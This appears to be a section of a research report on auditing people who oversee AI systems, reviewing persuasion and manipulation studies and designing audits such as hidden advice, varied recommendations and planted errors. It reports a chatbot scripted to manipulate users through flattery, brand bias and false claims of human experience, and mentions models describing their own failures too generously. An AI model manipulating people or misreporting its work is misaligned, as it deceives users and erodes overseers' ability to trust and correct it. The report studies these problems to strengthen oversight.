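Telling people that their autocomplete tool was slanted did not reduce its effect on their opinions. A warning about a chatbot did reduce its influence in DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each participant spent three rounds discussing with ChatGPT an economic belief that they held but most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT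 to argue for the economists' view without deceiving anyone.

Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The rest read either a milder or a stronger message that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The stronger message also included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a leading politician from that party, and true statements about Altman's political donations and remarks.

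Among people who read no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points (23% less) after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 points (28% less) after the stronger one. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than the general warning did. Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken belief, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger partisan warning.

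Wilson and Brekke's conditions may explain why this warning worked. It told people which way the chatbot supposedly leaned, and it gave them a motive to resist, since few people want the other party to persuade them. They could also act on the warning, because they could reply to each of the chatbot's arguments in turn. In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. People using autocomplete don't have this opportunity, because the slant appears within the sentences they are writing.

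The two results may also conflict less than they appear to. The autocomplete tool caused a shift of nearly half a point, so a warning that reduced it by 28% would have made a difference of about 0.14 points, which an experiment could easily miss.

However, ChatGPT was arguing for what most economists believe, so people who resisted it more because of the partisan warning ended up further from expert opinion. The warning gave no information about whether any particular argument was good. The experiment can't show whether the warning made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones, because the chatbot always argued for the consensus. Most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning.

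People who had read a partisan warning also rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and it had in fact changed their opinions less. As a group, they seem to have known this. But their ratings may be response substitution again. Someone who has just learned that a chatbot favours her opponents might call it unpersuasive to express her dislike, regardless of how much it changed her opinion.

Overseers rarely have an opposing party, but an institution could still tell them which direction of bias to expect from a system, for instance that a model tends to describe its own failures too generously. An accurate warning of this kind would be more useful than a general reminder that AI can be biased. But if the model has improved and the institution hasn't updated the warning, overseers who follow it will correct for an influence that no longer exists.

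### Alerts during the conversation

Users have to keep an advance warning in mind throughout a long conversation, even though most of what the system writes may be good. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that gives warnings when they apply. A second AI reads each message, and when it detects a manipulative one, an animated dog beside the chat barks and asks the user to think again.

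In the experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to attempt manipulation in 10 of its 28 messages. In those messages, it flattered the user, favoured one brand, claimed human experiences, introduced topics the user hadn't raised or gave harmful advice. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative. The researchers also recorded how often participants followed the manipulative messages' recommendations.

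Each of five groups had 30 people:

| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning clearly reduced compliance. After the chatbot praised a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative, half of the participants in the group without help chose it, compared with 13% of those given the dismissable warning. Yet the group with this warning flagged hardly any more messages than the group without help, and afterwards reported no greater awareness of manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged no messages.

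Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate things. People flagged claims to human experience more often than any other manipulation (14%), but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with them. When warned, people resisted more but did not report more manipulation. An institution that judged the warnings by users' self-reports would have concluded that they didn't work.

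There are simpler explanations for the low flagging rate. People may see no point in flagging a message after watching a dog bark at it, or they may notice flattery and not bother to flag it. Compliance is also an imperfect measure, because every group met the same manipulations and nobody knows how many of the recommendations people would have followed if the chatbot had made them neutrally.

The warnings also appeared too often. In the group that could dismiss them, the average person saw warnings for about 9 of the 10 scripted manipulations and 4 of the 18 ordinary messages, so nearly a third of the warnings were false according to the researchers' script. Because the compliance rate covers only the manipulative recommendations, it can't show whether the warnings helped people identify those or just made them more suspicious of everything the chatbot suggested.

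Requiring people to reply in writing to each warning did not clearly help, and the result does not suggest that more effort gives more protection. The groups were too small to establish that written replies worked worse than warnings people could dismiss. An organisation that makes its reviewers type a justification every time they agree with a system may be adding work for no benefit.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also point out that this kind of monitor adds a second layer of persuasion. If a dog can change which hotel people choose without their reporting any greater awareness, one built with bad intentions could do the same. An overseer who uses one AI to guard against another might be influenced by either, so somebody needs to check both.

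### Showing who made which decision

Another kind of tool analyses a conversation after it ends. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) built one that breaks a task into small requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch", and uses an AI to trace whether the user or the model introduced each. It also looks for indirect contributions, such as a draft from the model that prompts the user to ask for something new. In 638 real conversations, people mostly chose the direction and let the model fill in details. The models accounted for 11 to 26% of the shaping of goals overall, but for a larger share of the specific requirements.

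Ten frequent AI users then planned a trip with a model, rated their own and the model's contributions from 1 to 5, and rated them again after seeing the tool's analysis. Their ratings of how much of the work they had carried out themselves fell by an average of 1.8 points. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

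After seeing the analysis, people changed their ratings of how much the model had shaped the goals by 1.6 points on average. Some raised their ratings and others lowered them, so the average rating fell by only 0.4 points. Some people therefore seem to have given the model too little credit before seeing the analysis, and others too much.

This is a very small study with no comparison group, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may have anchored on the scores the tool displayed. If so, the second set of ratings reflects those scores as much as the users' own insight. The analysis also measures contribution, which is different from influence, since the model may have suggested a rest stop that the user was about to ask for.

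For an overseer, the record might be more useful than the scores. If it showed that four of the five risks in her report first appeared in the model's draft, she and her manager would have something definite to consider. But it couldn't show her a sixth risk that nobody raised, and it wouldn't settle what to make of the four that came from the model. Kim and colleagues had two graduate students use the tool to review how students had used AI on an assignment. For the same student, one reviewer cut the grade from 100 to 0 and the other left it at 100.

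### Training without feedback

In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people given a short training briefing on the five kinds of manipulation flagged somewhat more messages and followed somewhat fewer recommendations, but both differences could be due to chance. After the longer training session, national risk analysts reasoned better but were not noticeably better at judging their own bias.

This may be because neither kind of training showed people how wrong they had been about themselves. A weather forecaster can learn from her mistakes because she sees the next day whether she was right. An overseer never finds out what she would have decided without the system, so years of practice may give her firm opinions about her independence without ever testing them.

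An institution could give her that feedback artificially. It could show her a system's analysis for a random half of a large set of practice cases and, after she scores each of those, ask what score she would have given without the analysis. If her reports are accurate, the average influence she reports should match the difference between her average scores on the two halves. If she reports −0.5 and the difference is −2, she has underestimated the influence by 1.5 points, and she could try again with new cases. One round might only teach her to subtract 1.5 from every estimate, which would fail as soon as she worked with a system that swayed her less. The exercise would therefore have to include systems that vary in persuasiveness, and some whose analyses ought to change her mind.

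## How can an audit detect influence on individual verdicts without asking the overseer?

The exercise for training overseers already compares their average scores with and without the system's analysis, a measurement that doesn't depend on what they say. An institution can make the same comparison in an overseer's ordinary work. It can also vary what the system recommends, have her commit to a verdict before she sees the recommendation, or plant cases with known answers.

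### Hiding the advice on random cases

Suppose an overseer approves or rejects software releases, and an AI system shows a recommendation beside each one. To audit her, the institution lets the system analyse every release as usual and stores its recommendations. Each time she opens a release, the software has a one-in-five chance of hiding the recommendation. Because the hiding is random, the two groups of releases should differ on average only in whether she saw the recommendation.

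Comparing her approval rates in the two groups could miss a large effect. If the system recommends approving half of the releases and rejecting the other half, and sways her equally in both directions, the extra approvals and extra rejections cancel out. It is better to count how often her verdict matches the system's stored recommendation:

influence on agreement = P(match | advice shown) − P(match | advice hidden)

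An audit can hide the system's advice on some cases and check how often the overseer still agrees with the system. If she matches it on 85% of the cases where she saw its advice and on 65% of the others, the advice raised her agreement by 20 percentage points. The 65% baseline is needed because competent judges often agree without consulting each other. An 85% agreement rate alone could come from a careful overseer of a good system or from someone who approves whatever she is shown. The sepsis experiment used this design, hiding the advice on one case per physician.

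Forensic laboratories have a close equivalent. A second firearms examiner usually checks the first one's conclusion, sometimes knowing what it was and sometimes not. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe the only study of how knowing the first conclusion affects firearms examinations. The odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times higher when she didn't know it. For example, if examiners who knew the first conclusion disagreed in 2% of cases, those who didn't would disagree in about 9%. The effect was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study used real casework, where nobody knew the right answers, so it couldn't show whether the extra disagreements were corrections or mistakes.

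Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, reports that in April 2024 an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling jurors that a second examiner had verified a firearms examiner's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew those conclusions before checking them.

The main weakness of hiding advice is that an overseer can see that it's missing. If she guesses that the institution is auditing those cases, she may take more care over them than she would in a job without AI, and the comparison will then overstate how much the AI changes. Hiding the advice often enough to make its absence routine should help. The institution also loses whatever real help the system would have given on those cases, though a colleague who has seen the advice could review the verdicts before anyone acts on them. And the comparison can't detect influence from her months of earlier work with the system.

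### Varying what the system recommends

An auditor can avoid the problem of conspicuous gaps by showing a recommendation every time and randomizing which one. This requires cases where either verdict is defensible. Specialists who haven't seen the system's advice pick out releases that a reasonable person could approve or reject. For each, the auditor prepares one analysis that recommends approval and another of similar length and quality that recommends rejection. The software picks one at random, the overseer reads it and gives her verdict, and the auditor calculates:

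influence of the recommendation = P(approve | AI says approve) − P(approve | AI says reject)

A model often gives different answers when someone runs it several times on a borderline case, so the auditor may be able to choose at random between two analyses the model really produced, without fabricating either.

Face-matching experiments have used this method. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair came with a label, supposedly from face recognition software, that read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The researchers had made up the labels and asked people to disregard them, but the labels swayed people anyway.

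Curley and colleagues then tested 195 people, who watched 36 short videos of someone walking down a corridor and judged whether a face they saw afterwards belonged to that person. Before some of the judgements, they received a statement that the face matched or didn't match. When the person really was in the video, a "match" statement made people more accurate, more confident and faster. People who were better at recognising faces were no less affected, though only one participant qualified as a "super-recogniser". Because a true statement improved people's judgements here, a large difference in verdicts between the two recommendations isn't necessarily a sign of bad judgement.

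The experiment also included videos with no statement, and an audit should likewise include cases with no recommendation. Comparing the overseer's verdicts after "approve" and "reject" recommendations doesn't show what she would have decided without one. She might resist recommendations to reject but give in to recommendations to approve, which would worry a safety team more than an equal pull in both directions.

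This design also has drawbacks. Borderline cases leave the most room for influence, so an audit that uses only those will probably overstate the system's influence on routine work. One of the two analyses may be better written than the other. If the system starts to seem erratic, the overseer may stop trusting it, so the varied cases should be a small share of her work. A random draw also shouldn't settle a real release without a further check. An auditor could use closed cases instead, provided the overseer doesn't know that her verdict will have no effect.

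### An invented example

In an invented example, an auditor varies the system's recommendation on 200 borderline releases, so that it recommends approving 100 and rejecting the other 100. The overseer approves 62% of the first group and 48% of the second, so the estimated influence is 14 percentage points.

Chance could account for some of that, because one group may have happened to contain more releases that she would have approved anyway. The usual 95% interval for a difference d between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with n cases in each group, is:

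d ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 100 cases in each group, the square root is about 0.07, and the interval runs from about 0 to 28 points. So the result is consistent with the recommendation changing almost none of her verdicts or more than a quarter of them. If the percentages stay the same, quadrupling the cases to 400 in each group halves the interval's width, so it runs from about 7 to 21 points.

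An overseer who gets 20 suitable cases a week would need 10 weeks to finish the smaller audit and 40 weeks to finish the larger one. Eight overseers could finish the larger one in 5 weeks, but the result would be an average across all eight.

Even for a single overseer, the 14-point difference is an average over cases. The recommendation may have determined 14 verdicts in every hundred and had no effect on the rest. But if she distrusts the system on some subjects and does the opposite of what it recommends, the recommendation could have moved 30 verdicts towards it and 16 away, which also gives a difference of 14. The two percentages are compatible with as many as 52 verdicts moved towards the recommendation and 38 moved away.

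If the auditor assumes that she never reacts against the system, he can estimate how many of her approvals depended on its recommendation. Of every 62 approvals she gave when the system recommended approval, she would have given about 48 even if it had recommended rejection. The other 14 depended on the recommendation, so an approval picked at random from the 62 has a 14/62, or 23%, chance of being one of them. He can't tell which approvals those are, and collecting more releases would only make the estimate more precise.

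An institution can use this result to decide how much to rely on the overseer's approvals in general, or whether to change how the system presents its advice, but not to overturn a particular approval or to tell her that she was influenced on a particular occasion.

### Recording a verdict before the advice appears

To get a number for each verdict, the auditor can ask the overseer for two. She reads the case, records an unaided verdict and locks it so that nobody can edit it. The system's recommendation then appears, and she records a final verdict, which may be the same. Psychologists who study advice summarise the change as the weight of advice:

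weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose she first scores a release's risk at 6, the system recommends 3, and she settles on 4. The weight of advice is (4 − 6)/(3 − 6), or 0.67, because she moved two thirds of the way toward the system's score. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. In the experiment with household objects, the two groups' weights were about 0.16 and 0.22.

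The formula is undefined when the advice matches her first verdict, because the denominator is zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. If she starts at 6, the system recommends 5.9 and she ends at 5.5, her weight of advice is 5. Auditors should decide how to treat such cases before they look at the data. Averages can also mislead, since an average weight of 0.5 could mean that she always moves halfway to the system's recommendation or that she copies it half the time and ignores it otherwise. Looking at the whole spread of weights helps distinguish these patterns.

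Forensic science has a version of this procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. Dror explains that a fingerprint examiner must study and document the print from the crime scene before looking at the suspect's. An examiner who starts with the suspect's print may go looking for its features in a smudge. Curley and colleagues describe the basic procedure, in which the examiner writes down the distinctive features of the evidence before seeing any reference material, then documents every change she makes afterward. She shouldn't see some background information at all, such as whether the suspect has a criminal record, but Dror reports that more than 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examination mention it.

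A record of how the overseer changes her verdict after seeing the system's recommendation comes closer than any other design to showing influence on one verdict, but a second look alone could account for some of the changes. If she and the system are both fairly good judges, a second look would often move her towards its answer even if she hadn't seen it. The auditor can estimate this effect by having her take a second look without the recommendation on a random share of cases. Suppose she moves, on average, half of the way towards the recommendation when she sees it and a tenth of the way when she doesn't. The advice then accounts for only about four tenths of the distance. Because this correction is an average, it doesn't show how much of her change on a given case came from the second look.

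Writing down a verdict first may also make an overseer defend it more stubbornly than she would if she had seen the recommendation from the start. That may be a good reason to adopt the procedure, but the audit then measures the system's influence on her under the procedure, and probably understates it in a job where she reads the system's analysis first. As the experiment with moving dots showed, her first verdict may already contain habits she has picked up from the system. Lastly, she has to do every audited case properly without help, which can take as long as having no AI at all. An institution could limit the extra time by requiring a first verdict on only a random sample of cases, as long as she can't open the advice early on the others and learn to tell which cases are in the sample.

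### Planting cases where the system is wrong

None of these measurements shows whether the overseer was right to change her verdict. To test that, the auditor needs cases with known answers. He mixes these cases into her ordinary work and randomly assigns each one a correct recommendation, an incorrect one or none. No overseer sees the same case twice.

Here is an invented example with two overseers. Each judges 60% of the planted cases correctly when the advice is hidden, so on those cases she would agree with a correct recommendation 60% of the time and with an incorrect one 40% of the time:

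| | Agrees when the system is right | Agrees when the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Either overseer, advice hidden | 60% | 40% |
| Ana, advice shown | 90% | 45% |
| Beth, advice shown | 90% | 70% |

Correct advice raises both overseers' agreement by 30 points, so an audit that used only correct advice couldn't tell them apart. Incorrect advice raises Ana's agreement by 5 points and Beth's by 30. The auditor can subtract one effect from the other:

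learning = effect of correct advice − effect of incorrect advice

The result is 25 points for Ana, who mostly moves when there is a good reason to, and 0 for Beth, who moves just as far without one. The same comparison works with the weight of advice, which is higher for correct advice than for incorrect advice if the overseer is learning, and equal for both if she is following.

Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. If the system is right 80% of the time, Ana gets 83% of cases right and Beth gets 78%, up from 60% each without its advice. But Beth catches only 30% of the system's errors, half as many as she would catch on her own. An organisation that employs her to catch those errors is worse off showing her the system's recommendation, even though her overall accuracy rises by 18 points.

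The subtraction can mislead when an overseer already agrees with most correct recommendations before seeing them. If she agrees with 95% of them, correct advice can add only 5 points, and she may seem to be following the AI when she is simply good at easy cases. Small samples are also a problem, because an overseer who catches all 30 planted errors might still miss nearly 10% of such errors in the long run.

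### How laboratories and airports plant cases

The best-documented programme of this kind began in 2015 at the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory that mainly serves the city's police. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division invents a case, with a false name from a website, a plausible offence and a real police case number. The division prepares evidence with a known answer, such as blood with a measured alcohol content or a fingerprint from a staff volunteer. The evidence then goes through the police property room like any other. By 2018 the laboratory aimed for planted cases to equal about 5% of each section's monthly output.

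Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the division submitted 973 planted cases. Analysts finished 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023) recall in *Science, evidence, law, and justice* that practitioners had often called such testing impractical or even impossible. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) still includes an update on the programme, so it has lasted.

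The standard for "satisfactorily" was generous in the firearms section. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 planted cases up to June 2021. Examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But of the 529 comparisons where the right answer was "same gun" or "different gun", they called 225 (43%) inconclusive, including 31% of the true matches and 74% of the true non-matches. (The article's own figure of 40.3% seems to divide by a total that includes unsuitable items.) The laboratory had deliberately included some poor evidence and doesn't count "inconclusive" as an error, so many of these answers may have been sensible.

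People who oversee AI can usually avoid a verdict in a similar way, with an answer such as "needs further review". If an audit counts that answer as correct, an overseer can pass by always giving it, but if the audit counts it as wrong, she has a reason to guess. The auditor should decide how to score the answer before the test, and report how often she gives it when the system is right, when it is wrong and when she has no advice from it.

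Airports plant cases on a much larger scale. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically on 1 to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she sees something suspicious, and the system immediately tells her whether the threat was a projection. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

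Overseers are in much the same position as these screeners, who learn almost nothing from ordinary work about how many threats they miss because real threats are so rare. However, neither programme measures the influence of advice. A screener's 88% shows how well she finds threats. To learn whether an AI makes her better or worse at it, an airport would have to project threats both with and without the AI's verdict on the screen. The programmes show that institutions can plant cases for years in busy workplaces, but nobody seems to have used planted cases in this way to audit people who oversee AI.

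### When the overseer cannot judge alone

In scalable oversight, the overseer may have no useful opinion until the system helps her, and nobody may know the right answer. The designs depend on these things to different degrees:

| Design | Does she have to be able to judge unaided? | Does the auditor need right answers? | Does it involve deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the advice | Yes | No | No |
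| Varying the advice | No | No | Usually |
| Recording a verdict first | Yes | No | No |
| Planting cases | No, but it helps | Yes | Yes |

An overseer who can't judge a case can only guess at a first verdict, and she is right to abandon that guess. Suppose she knows nothing about a surgical question with two possible answers. She starts at 50%, the system gives one answer with 95% confidence, and she moves to 90%. She has moved 40 of the 45 points toward the system's figure, so her weight of advice is 0.89. Whether that is capitulation depends on the system's record. If only 75% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right, she should have moved to about 75%, for a weight of 0.56. So the weight of advice can still reveal excessive trust, but only if someone has checked enough of the system's earlier answers to know how accurate they are.

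Varying the AI's recommendation across similar cases is the most robust method, because it requires neither a competent first opinion from the overseer nor known correct answers. Suppose an overseer approves 95% of releases when the system recommends approval and 10% of similar releases when it recommends rejection. Deferring may be her best strategy, but her organisation should stop treating her verdict as an independent check. Choosing the cases is difficult because someone has to judge that either verdict would be defensible. If no specialist can judge that, the auditor could use closed cases and make sure that nobody acts on the new verdicts.

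An auditor can use planted cases even when nobody can say whether a whole piece of work is sound. He can put a flaw into a long analysis, for instance by changing a figure so that the conclusion no longer follows from the data. He doesn't know what else is wrong with the analysis, but he knows about that flaw and can check whether the overseer finds it. Threat image projection works the same way, since nobody has to identify everything in a passenger's bag before adding the image of a gun to its X-ray. The researchers who hid defects in a coding agent's work did something similar.

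For some subjects, an institution can also use old cases whose outcomes are now known, if the overseer doesn't know them. It can give her questions that a better-qualified specialist can settle, as in the 2022 experiment with an unreliable assistant. Or it can randomly choose which of two AI systems advises her and compare the resulting verdicts, instead of comparing verdicts reached with and without AI. This shows how much her verdict depends on which system she uses. It won't reveal an error that both systems share, and systems trained on similar material may share many.

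A panel's majority view is the most tempting substitute for a known correct answer, and perhaps the riskiest. Scurich and Albright discuss a 2023 commercial test of firearms examiners in which none of the four bullets came from the same gun as the sample. For each of three bullets, nearly half of the examiners' answers were "inconclusive". The testing company accepted "inconclusive" as correct, along with the true answer, because it was the most common response. A panel of overseers who all use the same AI could likewise agree on its mistake and mark down the one person who noticed it.

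### Do planted cases resemble real ones?

An overseer's result on planted cases applies to her real work only if the planted cases are about as hard as the real ones. Scurich and Albright argue that forensic tests often don't meet this condition. Error rates on one company's firearms tests are usually 1% or less, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. On the company's 2023 test, the rate of false matches was about 20% for the three hardest bullets. The higher rate reflects the difficulty of those bullets rather than a sudden drop in examiners' skill. An AI audit could likewise produce either figure, depending on how subtle its planted errors were.

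An auditor can plant only the errors he thinks of and knows how to make. A model's real mistakes may be better hidden, or may come with more persuasive arguments than the auditor could write. Collecting errors the system has actually made would be safer, although the collection would include only errors that somebody caught.

Planting test cases among real ones changes how people handle the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. People miss more targets when targets are rare. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told the students so after each one, the students also found more of the Ts in the other displays. In a second experiment, students looked for two letters, and the benefit depended on how often the extra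 displays contained each one. The benefit seemed to come mainly from making targets appear more common, and less from the feedback.

If this carries over to overseers, planted errors will make them more vigilant, but mainly towards similar errors. If an institution always plants faulty calculations, its reviewers may become excellent at finding faulty calculations, and the audit may overstate how well they find anything else. The audit's result would also stop applying if the institution stopped planting errors.

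### Overseers who spot the test

An overseer who recognises a planted case can ignore the system's advice there and follow it everywhere else. Suppose she catches 30% of the system's real errors. If she recognises a quarter of the planted errors as tests, and catches all of those and 30% of the rest, her measured rate will be about 48%.

People are good at spotting tests in work they know well. Houston's analysts noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality division began writing with the wrong hand. Another analyst noticed fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would hold one. A firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly called it a test, although she had never handled that gun. In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), the laboratory's director, Peter Stout, said his staff were trying to make bullets that look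 as if they had gone through a person and hit a wall.

The 51 tests that analysts reported recognising were 6% of the total, but the rate was 11% for seized drugs and 12% for firearms. Analysts may have recognised others without reporting them. To encourage reporting, the laboratory gives them a gift card for each test they correctly identify and charges them a dollar for each false alarm. The quality division learns from the reasons analysts give for suspecting a test, though Hundl and colleagues say the reward also made them hyperaware of the programme.

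In 2025, Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including Stout, published an analysis of how Houston's firearms examiners responded when they realised that a case was a test. Undark reports that the examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" in those cases. The finding rests on few people, since only 3 of the 11 examiners had spotted tests. Other forensic researchers dispute it, and the journal has opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. The figure is best treated as a warning that people may become more cautious when they know someone is checking, rather than as an estimate of how much.

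Some projected threats are also recognizable as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images and found that 34% contained either a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or a scenario that no terrorist would choose. The figure was 8% for threats projected onto bags and 65% for those projected onto loose items in a tray. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats. Similarly, a planted error in an AI's analysis could stand out if a person wrote it in a slightly different style from the AI's. Auditors could check for this by offering overseers a small reward for picking out the planted cases, with a penalty for wrong guesses, and seeing whether they do better than chance.

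### Consent, harm and cost

Planting a case means deceiving a colleague, at least for a while. Houston's analysts know that any case might be a test, but not which ones are. This seems a reasonable compromise, because they have agreed to the general practice and can object to how it works. It is much easier to defend than a secret programme, which staff would probably discover anyway. Airports go further by revealing each projected threat as soon as the screener responds. People who oversee an AI also deserve to be told afterwards which cases were planted and what the system got wrong. The auditor may have to wait until the round of tests is over, so that the overseer doesn't learn to recognise planted cases.

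The institution also has to protect people outside the test. Houston keeps its invented fingerprints in a local database and its test DNA out of the national one, so that neither can turn up in a real investigation. It tells police officers when it has used their names on a false request. In AI oversight, nobody should release software because of an approval that came from a test. If the institution trains the system on overseers' verdicts, it must remove those from tests, or an overseer who falls for a deliberate error will teach the system to repeat it.

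Answer keys can be wrong, which matters if a person's job depends on the result. When Houston's analysts gave an unexpected answer, the fault lay in how the laboratory had prepared the test. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated it. In the firearms tests, the examiners' answers on 12 comparisons were unusable because the invisible ink that identified which gun had fired the bullets had rubbed off or had never been applied. An institution should recheck the case before it blames an overseer for missing a planted error.

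Materials for these tests can be cheap. In 2018 Houston spent $28,901 on supplies for toxicology, mostly blood, and nothing on firearms or forensic biology. Labour costs more, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that the programme runs without a substantial budget increase, but warns that smaller laboratories without a quality division would struggle to copy it. A small AI safety team would face the same problem, since the people best able to invent a convincing error may be the ones it needs to test.

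Someone also has to collect and analyse the results. In a report completed in May 2016, GAO, the US government's audit office, found that some airports had failed to report required data on how well screeners identified prohibited items between 2009 and 2014. Officials weren't systematically analysing test results for national trends, and the Transportation Security Administration itself had judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable.

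## How can an audit detect slow or shared drift among overseers?

Hiding the AI's advice, or recording the overseer's verdict before she sees it, won't reveal influence that has built up over months of working with the system. For example, an overseer might rate the risk of the same kind of shortcut in a model's work as 6 when she starts her job and 4 a year later, both times before seeing any advice.

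*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in medical training with a similar result. Trainees received advice from an AI with a systematic bias, and when they later judged cases alone, they reproduced the bias. They had also learned from the AI, since they were slightly more accurate on cases where it had been right.

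Comparing the overseer with her colleagues won't reveal drift if they all use the same system. In a small study of video labelling, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), 18 people agreed more when they started from labels suggested by an AI. This may be because the AI corrected their mistakes, or because it led them all to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent opinions a panel really contains. If there are k judges and the average correlation between their errors is φ, then:

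effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If nine overseers' errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0), their votes count as nine independent votes. If sharing an AI system raises φ to 0.5, they count as only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8. An auditor needs cases with known answers to calculate φ, but the formula shows that even unanimous agreement may be weak evidence.

### Scoring the same cases again

The simplest way to look for slow drift is to have overseers score old cases again. The institution might store the evidence from 40 closed cases exactly as it stood, with the date, the scoring instructions and each overseer's original score, but without any AI analysis. Some months later, it gives the cases back to the overseers. Because the cases haven't changed, any change in the scores must come from the people scoring them.

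When an overseer rates the same item twice, much of the difference between the ratings may be noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings varied so much that one person's rating of an idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

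If the noise on different cases is unrelated, averaging over n cases divides that threshold by the square root of n. With 40 cases, it falls to 4.4/√40, or about 0.7 points, which is small enough to detect the overseer's shift from 6 to 4 if the shift affected most of her scores. At 15 minutes a case, 40 cases take each overseer 10 hours, so a team of eight doing this twice a year would spend 160 hours a year on it.

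An overseer who rescores the same cases may remember her old scores and repeat them to be consistent, and the auditor would then miss real drift. The auditor could instead divide the cases at random into several sets and give each overseer a different set each time. No overseer would score the same case twice, but the auditor would need more cases or more overseers to detect the same shift.

Tiredness and boredom can also look like drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a person who labelled about 120 images almost perfectly and then got sharply worse over the remaining 80. An overseer's scoring might worsen in the same way if she does her second round at the end of a long week, whatever system she uses.

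Two studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies show that even a large, real change is hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics introduced an AI that points out possible growths. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of examinations done without AI. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of such examinations.

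A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find such a decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but did about as well afterwards as before once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

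The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a modest decline, and it and the Polish study measured somewhat different things. Neither study included doctors who never used the AI, so a change in the mix of patients could have caused the Polish decline or hidden a Norwegian one. Both measured how well doctors found growths, not whether they tended to see cases as the AI does.

### Comparing overseers with people who don't use the system

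To separate the effect of a system from everything else that happened in the same months, an auditor needs a second group of qualified people who didn't use it. Both groups score the same dated cases at the start and again later. The auditor then calculates what economists call a difference in differences:

drift due to the system = (change among overseers who use it) − (change among people who don't)

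Here is an invented example, with average risk scores on 40 old cases:

| | January | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers who use the system | 6.0 | 5.1 | −0.9 |
| Panel that doesn't use it | 6.2 | 5.9 | −0.3 |

The overseers' ratings changed by −0.9 points, and those of the panel, whose members never used the system, changed by −0.3. The system's estimated effect is therefore −0.9 − (−0.3), or −0.6 points. Without the panel, the auditor would have attributed the whole 0.9-point change to the system.

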